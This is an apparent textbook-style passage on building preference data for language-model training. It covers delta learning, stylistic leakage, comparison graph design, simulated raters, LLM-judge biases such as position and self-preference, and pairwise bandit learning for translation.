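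Geng and colleagues ran a practical test by replacing the preference data of Tülu 3, an openly documented chat model. The original developers had collected responses from models with up to 72 billion parameters and paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o to score them. Geng and colleagues instead paired responses from two Qwen 2.5 models without a judge, always marking the 3-billion-parameter model's response as chosen and the 1.5-billion-parameter model's as rejected. Training on these pairs raised the policy's average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data.

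Labelling by model size produces some wrong labels, since the smaller model sometimes writes the better response. GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of the pairs. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) checked the rule against known answers to reasoning questions and found it less accurate. In most pairs both responses were wrong, and when only one was right, it came from the larger model about two thirds of the time. For one family of search models, preferring the 7-billion-parameter model's responses to the 3-billion-parameter model's made the student worse.

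Developers of open models have nevertheless adopted the method. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes 200,000 pairs used to train the family's reasoning models. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model wrote the chosen responses, and a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected responses. Training Olmo 3 further to imitate the larger model's responses had made it worse. Training on the pairs raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's score on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest from 66.2 to 70.7, but lowered its score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, from 37.0 to 34.4. For the chat models, the team added pairs labelled by a language model judge and found that the two kinds of data complemented each other.

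*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) reuses the Olmo 3 pairs for a mixture-of-experts model, which routes each token to a few of its many subnetworks. At first, DPO reduced accuracy. After the developers switched off the mechanisms that spread work evenly across the subnetworks, DPO improved helpfulness and preserved reasoning. The same recipe had not reduced accuracy in an ordinary model, so the pairs probably didn't cause the drop.

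### When style gives the label away

If one model writes every chosen output and another writes every rejected one, the policy can learn to recognize the writer instead of the quality. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how much a single feature of style reveals. If the feature appears in a share $p_c$ of the chosen model's outputs and $p_r$ of the rejected model's, someone who looks only at that feature can pick out the chosen output with accuracy

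$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

Suppose the chosen response always comes from one model and the rejected response from another. If the first model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the second in 30%, picking the response with bullet points, and guessing when both or neither have them, identifies the chosen response 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't change this.

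Real pairs can be much easier to tell apart. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model wrote the longer response in 82% of its pairs with a 0.6-billion-parameter one. In a comparison data set built from many models and labelled by a judge, the chosen response was longer in only 55% of pairs. On school mathematics problems, a simple classifier using only formatting, such as bold text and hash marks, perfectly separated the outputs of one pair of models.

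Training on data written by a single pair of models brought little benefit. It lowered a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model's average score on four benchmarks by 0.1 points, while training on the judged data raised it by 4.8. During training, policies became far better at distinguishing chosen from rejected outputs on the single-pair data, but their benchmark scores did not improve to match.

In that comparison, the judged data had both more sources of outputs and better labels. To test variety alone, Curci and colleagues drew outputs from nine models in three tiers of quality and always preferred the output from the higher tier. Compared with single pairs, this improved the average gain for three of four policies, in the best case from 0.8 to 2.0 points, but the results stayed well below those from judged data.

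These results conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, who matched the results of judged data using outputs from a single pair of models, including on a larger OLMo 2 policy. Curci and colleagues did not test that pair on its own, and some pairs may differ less in style than others. A team can easily check its own data by testing how well length and formatting predict the label. The check is also useful for pairs of a human text and a model output, where every chosen text may come from the same kind of writer.

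### How large the gap should be

Geng and colleagues built 21 data sets from all pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models and had GPT-4o score the responses from 1 to 5. Training helped more as the average score gap grew to about 0.55 points, after which the benefit levelled off. The chosen outputs had to be roughly as good as the policy's own, but making them better added little. Two data sets, both pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with another large one, made the 8-billion-parameter policy worse. This was probably because even the rejected responses were better than anything the policy could write, so training made good responses less likely.

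The gap also varies from pair to pair within a data set. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate the reasoning in 16,500 pairs of mathematical solutions. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps in rating worked as well as or better than training on all 16,500.

In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) took pairs from UltraFeedback, a public set of responses scored by a language model, and divided them into three groups by the gap between the two scores. They trained on 5,000 pairs from each group, and win rates fell as the gap shrank. When the two outputs are very similar, DPO can lower the probability of both.

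They trained the policy to imitate the chosen output in each pair with a gap below 0.5, about 7,400 of 61,000 pairs, instead of discarding those pairs. This raised a Llama model's length-controlled win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark from 9.4% with ordinary DPO to 14.4%, but the same model scored 4 to 5 points lower than with DPO on the Arena-Hard benchmark. The method is also sensitive to the cut-off, and raising it to 1 reduced the AlpacaEval 2 win rate to 6.5%.

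Pang and colleagues also tested whether it matters if both outputs in a pair are good or both are bad. They selected 2,000 pairs of each kind. The two outputs in each pair had identical scores, so the choice of the "better" one was close to arbitrary. The Llama model's win rate fell from 3.7% to 2.7% after training on good pairs and to 2.9% after training on bad ones. A Mistral model's win rate rose from 2.4% to 4.2% with good pairs and to 3.3% with bad ones. The experiment suggests that pairs without a gap in score are of little use at either level of quality. It can't show whether two good outputs with a clear gap are more useful than two bad ones with the same gap.

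Lee and colleagues ran a similar test on mathematics, where answers are right or wrong. Their policy scored 71.1% before training, 73.0% after learning to prefer correct solutions to incorrect ones, and 71.9% after training on pairs in which both solutions were incorrect. They conclude that the policy learned from the quality of the reasoning as well as from the final answer. However, training the policy to prefer incorrect solutions to correct ones also improved the score, so part of the gain may not have depended on the labels.

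### Which items to connect

When there are more than two outputs for an input, researchers also have to choose which ones to compare. For example, raters might judge four translations by comparing only A with B and C with D. If they prefer A to B and C to D 73% of the time each, then under the Bradley–Terry model A is 1 point better than B, and C is 1 point better than D. Qualities of 1, 0, 1 and 0 for A, B, C and D fit these verdicts perfectly, but so do 1, 0, 6 and 5, or 6, 5, 1 and 0. Collecting more verdicts on the same two pairs would not show whether A is better than C.

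Comparing B with C solves this. If raters split evenly, B and C are equal, and the four qualities must be 1, 0, 0 and −1, up to an added constant. The comparisons form a graph, with items as points and compared pairs as lines. The qualities are determined only if the graph is connected, meaning that a path of comparisons leads from every item to every other. Outputs for different prompts usually have no such path between them. This leaves an unknown constant in the rewards for each prompt, which does no harm when training the policy.

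Some connected graphs are much better than others. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah and colleagues prove that for $d$ items and $n$ comparisons with noise $\sigma$, the total squared error of the best-fitting qualities is on average at most

$$c\,\frac{\sigma^2 d}{\lambda_2\, n}$$

where $c$ does not depend on $d$, $n$ or the graph. The number $\lambda_2$ measures how well connected the graph is. It is the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that has, on its diagonal, the share of comparisons involving each item and, elsewhere, minus the share spent on each pair. For four items it is 0 with only A–B and C–D, 0.20 for the chain A–B–C–D, 0.33 if one item is compared with each of the others, and 0.67 if raters compare all six pairs equally often.

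The chain does badly because errors add up along it. If each of 60 comparisons reports the size of the gap with noise that has a standard deviation of 1 point, each neighbouring pair on the chain gets 20 comparisons, and the estimated gap between A and D has a variance of 3/20, or 0.15. The variance falls to 0.05 if the same 60 comparisons are spread evenly over all six pairs.

The difference grows with the number of items. Error grows at the slowest possible rate, proportional to $d^2/n$, when raters compare all pairs or when they compare every item with one central item (a star). Worst-case error grows at least as fast as $d^3/n$ for a chain or for two dense clusters joined by a single link. When Shah and colleagues tested five graphs with crowdworkers on three tasks, comparing all pairs generally did best and the chain worst.

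A star, which pairs one central output with each of the others, is attractive in practice because ten outputs need only 9 pairs instead of 45. The central output should be of middling quality, because if it is so bad that everyone prefers all the others, the verdicts give almost no information about how the others differ.

The advice to train on large gaps applies when each pair gets a single verdict, as most training pairs do. If the two outputs are nearly equal, that verdict is close to a coin toss. When many raters judge the same pair, even a 55–45 split is informative.

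### What the rater may answer

| Format | Possible answers | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice between two | 2 | Which is better |
| Choice with a tie option | 3 | Which is better, if the rater sees a difference |
| Choice with three strengths | 6 | Which is better and roughly by how much |
| Best of four | 4 | How the best compares with each of the others |
| Full ranking of four | 24 | The order of all six pairs, without the size of any gap |

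A forced choice is quick, but it hides the difference between a confident verdict and a guess. A tie option keeps that difference, at the cost of a new inconsistency, because some raters use it far more readily than others. Developers can discard ties, or use them to push the two rewards together by counting each tie as half a win for each side:

$$L_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(\Delta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

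Here $\Delta$ is the difference between the two rewards. The loss is smallest, at 0.69, when the rewards are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2.

Recording how strongly a rater prefers one output recovers some of the information that scores carry and plain comparisons lose, and it helped the reward models trained on HelpSteer2-Preference. It also lets a team find pairs with large gaps in quality without collecting scores. But it brings back part of the calibration problem, since one rater's "much better" may be another's "slightly better".

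Asking people to pick the best of several outputs yields more comparisons for the same amount of reading. Shah and colleagues prove that, for a small fixed number of options, the error still scales as $d^2/n$, so the number of options changes only the constant factor. They cite a recommendation from psychology to show people no more than seven options at once.

### Splitting a ranking into pairs

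A ranking of $K$ outputs contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, which is 6 for four outputs and 28 for eight. Rankings therefore seem to provide many pairs for little labeling effort. *GroupDPO* (2026) tests a form of DPO that uses all pairs from groups of eight outputs.

The pairs from one ranking are not independent judgments. A rater who puts A above B and B above C has also ranked A above C. Four outputs make six pairs, and separate forced choices on those pairs could come out in 64 ways, but only 24 of them form a ranking. A single mistake can also affect several pairs. If the rater misreads A and puts it last instead of first, three of the six pairs are wrong.

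Treating the pairs as independent also gives the wrong probabilities. For three equally good outputs, multiplying the Bradley–Terry probabilities of the three pairs gives each ranking a probability of 1/8. There are six possible rankings, so the correct figure is 1/6. The missing quarter belongs to circular results (A over B, B over C, C over A), which a ranking can't contain. The Plackett–Luce model avoids the error by treating a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of all the outputs, then the best of those remaining. At each step, the probability of choosing output $i$ is

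$$\frac{e^{q_i}}{\sum_j e^{q_j}}$$

where the sum runs over the outputs still available. With two outputs this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

When rankings are split into pairs for training, dividing each ranking's loss by its number of pairs stops a ranking of eight outputs from counting almost five times as much as a ranking of four. All pairs from one ranking should also stay together in either the training set or the test set, because a model trained on A over B and B over C will easily predict A over C in the test.

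### Comparisons from ordinary users

Chat services such as ChatGPT sometimes show a user two responses and ask which is better. Users know what they wanted from their own prompts, but nobody pays them to be careful. The service also can't easily check their judgments by planting test questions or repeating a comparison, as it could with hired raters.

Cai and Li propose to find the careless users by taking the two responses from different models, one known to be stronger. Attentive users should choose the stronger model's response more often than not, while users who click at random should choose it half the time. If $\mu$ is the rate at which a fully attentive user chooses the stronger model, then a user with attentiveness $\eta$, between 0 and 1, chooses it with probability

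$$\frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

Suppose $\mu$ is 0.74 and a user picks the stronger model in 31 of 50 comparisons, or 62%. The user's estimated attentiveness is $(0.62 - 0.5)/(0.74 - 0.5) = 0.5$, with a standard error of almost 0.3 because there are only 50 comparisons. Cai and Li therefore use an algorithm that combines each user's record with an estimate of how attentiveness varies across all users. They then discard the comparisons of the least attentive users.

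The test used 400 simulated users with 50 comparisons each. A reward model supplied the attentive answers, and the careless answers were random. Keeping the 80% of users who seemed most attentive raised the trained model's win rate against its starting version by 1 to 6 points in all four settings. The filter needs responses from two unequal models. When both responses came from the same model, it didn't help, although removing the users who really were careless would have raised the win rate from 59% to 67%.

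Real users may be harder to sort than simulated ones, because the simulation assumes that careless people choose at random. Some may instead always pick the longer response or the one on the left. If the stronger model usually writes more, a user who always picks the longer response will look attentive. The method also assumes that $\mu$ is the same for everyone. It could therefore mistake a careful user for a careless one and discard their votes if they ask simple questions that both models answer well, or prefer the weaker model's style.

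## Simulating preference judgments

Cai and Li tested their filter on simulated users, and much of the research on preference training also relies on simulated raters, partly because human judgments are expensive. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, paid crowdworkers about $3,000 to compare 10,000 pairs of chat responses, and another $242 for each model they evaluated. Their simulated raters labelled 1,000 pairs for $6. Experiments that collect new judgments throughout training need even more of them. In *Stochastic Structured Prediction under Bandit Feedback*, Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues (2016) tested a pairwise method that needed about 115,000 comparisons to reach its best translation model, and they ran it three times to average out random variation.

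Simulation also makes experiments repeatable. Researchers can test two algorithms with the same simulated rater, or change only the rater's error rate. Because they define what counts as quality, they can measure whether the policy improved even when the labels it learned from were wrong.

### A hidden reference as the judge

In machine translation, the usual simulated rater is a program with access to a reference translation.

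1. The program takes a sentence from a translated corpus and shows the policy only the source side.
2. The policy samples two translations.
3. The program scores each one against the hidden reference.
4. It turns the two scores into a preference label, with or without added errors.
5. The learner updates the policy using the two translations and the label.

Sokolov and colleagues scored translations with a version of BLEU adapted to single sentences, and Kreutzer and colleagues used gGLEU in their 2017 experiments.

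The scores still give the learner some information about the reference, and more each time a sentence is repeated. In *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) trained on simulated scores for German-to-English translations. The average sentence-level BLEU of the sampled translations had risen by 2.82 points after one pass through the data and by 6.73 after five, though few real users would rate five translations of the same sentence.

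### Three ways to turn scores into a label

Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the scores of the first and second output. Three labels are common:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{binary:} \quad & 1 \text{ if } r_1 > r_2, \text{ otherwise } 0 \\
\text{clipped difference:} \quad & \max(r_1 - r_2,\, 0) \\
\text{soft:} \quad & \sigma(r_1 - r_2)
\end{aligned}$$

For scores of 0.40 and 0.30, the binary label is 1, the clipped difference is 0.10 and the soft label is $\sigma(0.10) = 0.525$.

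| Scores | Binary | Clipped difference | Soft | Soft, difference × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 and 0.30 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.525 | 0.731 |
| 0.30 and 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.475 | 0.269 |
| 0.35 and 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.90 and 0.10 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.690 | above 0.999 |
| 1.00 and 0.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.731 | above 0.999 |

The binary label contains only the information a forced choice would give. When the first output is better, the clipped difference also gives the size of the gap, which makes it more informative than most real comparisons. Unlike the soft label, neither distinguishes a tie from a win for the second output.

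Sokolov and colleagues defined the first two labels on losses instead of rewards, so a positive label means that the first output in a pair is worse, and training aims to make such pairs rare. They tuned the type of label as a hyperparameter. Kreutzer and colleagues dropped the clipping, so a pair in the right order also produces an update.

Soft labels require attention to the scale of the scores. Scores between 0 and 1 differ by at most 1, so the label must lie between $\sigma(-1) = 0.269$ and $\sigma(1) = 0.731$. A simulated rater who answered with these probabilities would choose a worthless translation over a perfect one 27% of the time. For the pair with scores of 0.40 and 0.30, the rater would be close to guessing, and the better translation's lead would need about 1,600 answers to reach twice its standard error.

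The remedy is to multiply the difference by a constant $k$ before applying the logistic function, giving $\sigma(k(r_1 - r_2))$. With $k = 10$, the same pair gets a label of 0.731, and about 19 answers are enough. The value of $k$ can be estimated from human data. If people choose the better translation 70% of the time when scores differ by 0.10, then $k = \ln(0.7/0.3)/0.10$, or about 8.5.

A soft label can also serve directly as a training target. If a reward model fits the unscaled labels perfectly, it reproduces the original scores up to a constant for each input. No reward model can fit binary labels without errors perfectly, because a larger reward difference always lowers the Bradley–Terry loss further. Experiments with the two kinds of label may therefore need different settings for the penalty on drifting from the reference model.

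### Coarse, noisy and skewed scores

All three labels so far come from a simulated rater who always knows the true score $s$. Nguyen and colleagues modelled three ways in which human scores differ from $s$. Their learner received single scores, but the same distortions can be applied to scores before computing any of the three labels.

People use coarse scales, so the first distortion rounds the score to the nearest of $g + 1$ evenly spaced values. With $g = 5$, scores of 0.40 and 0.30 both become 0.4, and the preference between them disappears.

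The second distortion adds random noise. Nguyen and colleagues fitted its size to crowdworkers' ratings of 7,200 translations on a 100-point scale. Raters disagreed most about middling translations, and the fitted standard deviation was

$$\sigma(s) = \begin{cases} 0.64\,s - 0.02 & \text{if } s < 50 \\ 67 - 0.67\,s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The noise has a standard deviation of 25.6 points for a translation with a true score of 40, and 19.2 points for one with a true score of 30. If the errors are independent, the difference between the two noisy scores has a standard deviation of 32 points, so the worse translation gets the higher score about 38% of the time.

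The third distortion simulates harsh and lenient raters by replacing $s$ with $s^\rho$, where $\rho$ is above 1 for harsh raters. At $\rho = 4$, scores of 0.40 and 0.30 shrink to 0.026 and 0.008. Their order stays the same, so a binary label from one rater would not change, but the clipped difference falls from 0.10 to less than 0.02.

Most of these distortions had little effect on the translation models. Rounding made no difference if at least six values remained, and even scores of only 0 or 1 improved the models by at least a point. Most levels of skew preserved at least 90% of the gain, but the most extreme level cut it by 35% for Chinese-to-English. Noise was the most harmful. It had no effect at a fifth of the human variance, but at the full human variance it cut the gain by about 30%.

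These results are encouraging only for raters whose scores follow quality on average, which the eBay shoppers' star ratings did not. The noise model also draws a new error for every rating, but real errors often depend on the sentence. Every rater can misjudge a misleading translation in the same way, and averaging more ratings won't remove that error.

### Teachers who err, skip or call ties

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) simulated errors in the comparisons themselves. The learners were simulated robots, and a teacher compared two short clips of a robot's movement using the hidden reward summed over each clip, $r_1$ and $r_2$. The same procedure works for text if $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores of two outputs.

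1. If both scores are below a skip threshold, the teacher gives no answer.
2. Otherwise, if the scores differ by less than a tie threshold, the teacher calls a tie.
3. Otherwise, the teacher picks the first with probability $\sigma(k(r_1 - r_2))$.
4. With probability $\epsilon$, the teacher gives the opposite answer by mistake.

A pair with the earlier scores of 0.40 and 0.30 passes the first two checks when the skip threshold is 0.2 and the tie threshold is 0.05. In the third step, with $k = 10$, the teacher favours the first output with probability 0.731. A mistake rate of $\epsilon = 0.1$ reduces this to $0.731 \times 0.9 + 0.269 \times 0.1 = 0.685$.

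Lee and colleagues started with a perfect teacher and varied one fault at a time. They also tested a short-sighted teacher, who gives each step in a clip 10% less weight than the step after it. In a 50-step clip, the first step then gets less than 1% of the last step's weight.

They trained two algorithms on four tasks, with ten runs each. Both algorithms learned fairly well from teachers who skipped comparisons or called ties but made no errors. Both often did badly when the teacher gave wrong answers, either from a 10% mistake rate or from the logistic choice with $k = 1$. On the difficult task of making a four-legged robot walk, teachers who skipped or called ties were more useful than one who always picked the better clip. Label smoothing, which replaces labels of 1 and 0 with 0.95 and 0.05, barely helped against mistakes.

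This supports letting raters skip pairs they can't judge. However, the evidence comes from robots with a numerical reward. Simulated teachers also skip exactly the pairs they should, while a tired human rater may skip pairs because they are long.

The choice of error model can also determine the result of an experiment. A fixed mistake rate mislabels clear pairs as often as close ones, so selecting pairs with large score gaps would not make the labels more reliable. The logistic model instead concentrates errors on close pairs. *PB²* (2025) takes this to an extreme with a simulated teacher that answers at random when the two scores differ by less than a set share of the larger one. With a share of 30%, scores of 0.40 and 0.30 get a random label because their difference of 0.10 is below the threshold of 0.12.

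### Thirteen model judges with flipped labels

Chat responses rarely have a reference to score against, so AlpacaFarm replaces the scoring program with language models. Dubois and colleagues built 13 judges from GPT-4, ChatGPT and an older OpenAI model, Davinci003. The judges differed in their instructions, examples and answer formats, and two had instructions to prefer long or short responses. To imitate human inconsistency, they also flipped 25% of the training labels. They did this by choosing half of the labels at random, which flips the same share on average and halves the number of model calls.

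Before the flips, the judges agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers on 65% of pairs, compared with 66% for another crowdworker. Flipping a quarter of the labels would lower the judges' agreement to 57.5%. The judges also shared people's preference for longer responses, choosing the longer one 64% of the time, compared with 62% for people.

The main test was whether simulated feedback ranks training methods in the same order as human feedback. Dubois and colleagues trained models on simulated labels and evaluated them with the simulated judges, then repeated the process with human labels and human judges. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98. This figure includes existing models such as GPT-4, for which only the evaluation differed. Without them, the correlation was 0.94 across only six models.

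With human labels, heavy optimization against a reward model first raised and then lowered the win rate. The noisy pool of judges reproduced this decline, mostly because of its flipped labels. A single GPT-4 judge did not, although it agreed with people just as often. An experimenter who relied on that judge would have concluded that the methods could safely run for much longer. However, Dubois and colleagues chose to flip 25% of the labels because that was the lowest rate they tried that produced the decline, so the match with human data is partly a result of that choice.

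A realistic simulator does not necessarily produce good training labels. People preferred the responses of a model trained on the noisy labels to the baseline's 43% of the time, no better than the 44% for the model before preference training. Training on labels from the single GPT-4 judge gave 50%, and training on human labels gave 55%. Settings also transferred poorly. The best penalty for drifting from the starting model was 0.02 with human labels and 0.002 with simulated ones. The simulator is useful for choosing a method, but the method still needs tuning on human judgments.

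### Prompting a judge

A typical prompt for a model judge contains the input, both outputs, the criteria and a required answer format. Small changes to the prompt can affect the judgments. ChatGPT sometimes did not choose, even when instructed to, until Dubois and colleagues asked for a short explanation followed by a true-or-false field. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), GPT-5.4 had a false positive rate of 43%. Adding one sentence that asked for conservative judgments raised its agreement with the human majority from a kappa of 0.40 to 0.48.

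*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that reordering the criteria or the scores listed in a rubric can also shift a judge's answers. A team that tunes a prompt should therefore measure agreement on pairs it did not use for tuning.

### Position bias and the order-swap check

Many model judges favour an output because of its position in the prompt. The order-swap check detects this by presenting each pair twice, once in each order. If the judge picks the output in the same position both times, its verdict depends on position.

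*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested whether judges gave the same verdict when the order of the two responses was swapped. Across 1,120 pairs, verdicts were inconsistent for 25% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and 76% with Llama 3 8B. Newer and larger judges are also inconsistent. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), Ai, Liu and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on responses that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. Even the most stable judges changed about a quarter of their decisions after a swap. This was a hard test, because position bias is strongest when two outputs are close in quality, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026).

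The direction of the bias also varies between judges. The AlpacaFarm judges tended to prefer the first output, while in *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favored the second. Among 908 pairs of summaries for which its verdict changed with the order, it chose whichever summary came second both times in 794 cases and whichever came first both times in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no overall bias. A correction designed for one judge may therefore make another worse.

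Randomizing the order stops the bias from favouring either output on average, but the judgments are still noisy. If a judge's verdict depends on order for 25% of pairs, a single judgment in random order is random for those pairs. Asking in both orders takes twice as many judgments but identifies those pairs, so researchers can drop them or count them as ties.

A further option is to estimate the bias, as *DIAL* (2026) does by adding a term for display order to the Bradley–Terry model:

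$$P(\text{first output preferred}) = \sigma(q_1 - q_2 + \delta)$$

Suppose a judge prefers output A 81.8% of the time when it comes first and 62.2% when it comes second. The log-odds are 1.5 and 0.5. Their average, 1.0, is A's lead in quality, and half their difference, 0.5, is the position effect $\delta$. Without this effect, the judge would prefer A 73.1% of the time.

Passing the swap check doesn't make a judge accurate. A judge that always picks the longer response passes perfectly.

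### Whether judges favour their own writing

Dubois and colleagues found that simulated raters also preferred outputs from the model behind the rater. This self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model's own outputs may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the judge's scores for its own responses with trusted reference scores for the same responses. If the judge gives itself an 8 where the reference score is 7, the extra point counts as self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) adds a control for weak judges, which may choose their own wrong answers because the questions are too hard for them. It measures self-preference as how much more often a judge favours its own inferior answer than a similarly inferior answer from an equally capable model.

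Self-preference can disappear under tighter controls. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models judge selections instead of written text, which removed stylistic clues. The judges showed no self-preference when they did not know who had made a selection. Scores rose when a label attributed the selection to the judge itself and fell when a label attributed it to another model, whether or not the labels were true. Hiding the source of each output is therefore an easy precaution.

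Style can still reveal the source of ordinary text. Earlier research summarized in *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) suggests that judges prefer text they find predictable, which would favour their own outputs and those of similar models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews evidence that judges also favour outputs from models in their own family.

The risk of judge bias depends on where the paired outputs come from. If both come from the same policy, the judge can't favor one model over another, though it can still favor more predictable text. If they come from different models, as in delta learning or when measuring a win rate against a baseline, a judge related to one of the models could favor that model's output in every comparison.

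### How often judges agree with people

Judges usually agree with human annotators when the question is clear. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a judge and human annotators decided whether a response broke a specific rule. The judge agreed with the annotators 86.7% of the time, nearly as often as the annotators agreed with each other (88.9%).

Open-ended preferences are harder to simulate. For the interface recommendations, switching the judge from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 raised kappa from 0.48 to 0.59, still below the 0.72 between experts. Ai and colleagues concluded that none of their eight judges could replace people for comparing advertisement placements. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model trained on the human comparisons predicted new comparisons better than any of the eight judges, so the human preferences contained a pattern that the larger models missed.

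*AltRA-Test* (2026) covers the widest range of data. It replaces one human annotation per item with a model's and tests whether agreement within the panel drops. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and data set. On most data sets of preferences between generated outputs, agreement among humans was below 0.2, so a judge can pass there without being reliable.

A judge can look better than it is when it is compared with a majority vote but people are compared with each other. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a judge agreed with the majority of people on 72% of choices between arguments, while pairs of people agreed on only 56%. But a majority vote is less noisy than one person's answer, as *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) warns about its own similar result. Suppose 70% of people prefer A in every pair. Two people then agree 58%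 of the time, while a judge that always picks A agrees with the majority of three people 78% of the time. Much of the gap comes from comparing the judge with a vote. *STATe-of-Thoughts* also ran a fairer test, which compared the judge and each person in turn with the remaining people. The judge did at least as well as the person 84% of the time.

The second detail is whether agreement rates include ties. *MindTailor* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which people agreed about 63% of the time with ties included and 81% without them. *MindTailor*'s own judges agreed with one another on 66% to 76% of pairs with ties included and 82% to 91% without them.

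### What simulation hides

Labels computed from hidden scores always fit a single ranking of the outputs. If the simulator also uses the logistic formula, the Bradley–Terry model describes the labels exactly, which makes any method that assumes this model look better than it should. Real raters' choices may not fit one ranking, and model judges' choices often don't. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven models to compare items in four domains, including jokes and moral dilemmas. The models' choices contained more contradictions than noise around a single ranking could explain, even with the prompt wording and order held fixed.

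The hidden score may also be a poor measure of what people prefer. A policy trained and tested on BLEU can improve its score by matching the reference's wording, even where a reader would prefer another phrase. In robot control, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites findings that summed reward, the basis of B-Pref's labels, predicts human choices less well than regret, which measures how far behaviour falls short of the best available. A person may prefer a clip of a robot making good progress from a bad position over a clip of it wasting a good position, even if the second clip earns more reward.

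A simulated rater always understands the task and never gets bored, stops answering, or rates the photograph instead of the translation. Simulation therefore can't show whether the instructions and interface work, but a small pilot with human raters can test both.

### What a simulation report should disclose

- The hidden measure of quality, and whether the final evaluation uses the same one. A second measure or a sample of human judgments makes the result more convincing.
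- The formula for the label, the range of the scores, any scaling constant and the handling of ties.
- The type and rate of errors, where the rate came from, and whether asking about the same pair again produces a new error or the same one.
- The number of judgments, and how often each input came up.
- Any overlap with earlier training data. Over 95% of the sentences in Nguyen and colleagues' feedback phase had already appeared in supervised training, although their test sentences had not.
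- For a model judge, its exact version, prompt and sampling settings, and its relation to the models that wrote the outputs.
- The order-swap error rate, and what happened to inconsistent pairs.
- Agreement with people on the same kind of pairs, next to agreement between people calculated in the same way.

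## Training directly on the model's own sampled pairs

A training procedure can update the model on each preference label, simulated or human, as soon as it arrives, without fitting a reward model or storing the pair. Sokolov and colleagues analysed this method in 2016 on linear translation models, where it beat learning from scores. A year later Kreutzer and colleagues adapted it to neural models, where it did much worse than learning from scores. Much of the difference probably comes from how the neural version builds its pairs.

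### The expected pairwise loss

Take an ordered pair of outputs, $y_i$ and then $y_j$, and treat the order as the model's claim that $y_i$ is better. The loss is 1 if the judge prefers $y_j$ and 0 otherwise. The expected pairwise loss is the average of this loss over pairs sampled from the model. Kreutzer's thesis states the same objective as a reward to maximize, and the formulas below follow it:

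$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\langle y_i, y_j\rangle \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\Delta(y_i, y_j)\big], \qquad \Delta(y_i, y_j) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y_i \text{ is better} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Without ties, the reward is 1 minus the loss, so raising the average reward lowers the average loss by the same amount.

Anyone implementing the method from the original papers should check the signs. The 2017 paper reverses the difference used in the 2016 loss, which makes the loss positive when $y_i$ is better, but it still minimizes that loss. Implemented as printed, this would train the model to rank outputs in the wrong order. Since the models improved, the experiments presumably used the correct sign.

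The two outputs have to come from different distributions. If the procedure sampled both from the policy, $y_i$ would win half of the comparisons however good the policy was, so $J$ would always be 0.5 and its gradient would be zero.

### Negating the weights of a linear model

A linear model describes each output by a list of features $\phi(x, y)$, such as which phrase translations it uses, and gives it the score $s(y) = w^\top \phi(x, y)$, where $w$ holds the weights. The probability of an output is proportional to $e^{s(y)}$. Sokolov and colleagues make the probability of a pair proportional to $e^{s(y_i) - s(y_j)}$, which splits into two factors:

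$$p_w(\langle y_i, y_j\rangle \mid x) = p_w(y_i \mid x)\; p_{-w}(y_j \mid x)$$

The procedure can therefore sample $y_i$ from the policy and $y_j$ from the same model with all its weights negated, which makes the policy's least likely outputs the most likely. The pairs are not strictly on-policy, because only $y_i$ comes from the policy.

Suppose an input has three candidate translations with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The policy gives them probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the negated model gives them the same probabilities in reverse. The pair with the top candidate as $y_i$ and the bottom one as $y_j$ has a probability of 0.665 × 0.665 = 0.443, while the opposite order has a probability of 0.008. In general, a pair is $e^{2(s(y_i) - s(y_j))}$ times as likely to be drawn with $y_i$ first as with $y_j$ first. When the procedure draws two different outputs, it therefore puts $y_i$ first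 with probability $\sigma(2(s(y_i) - s(y_j)))$, which is the Bradley–Terry formula with the score difference doubled. Training makes this implicit prediction agree with the judge.

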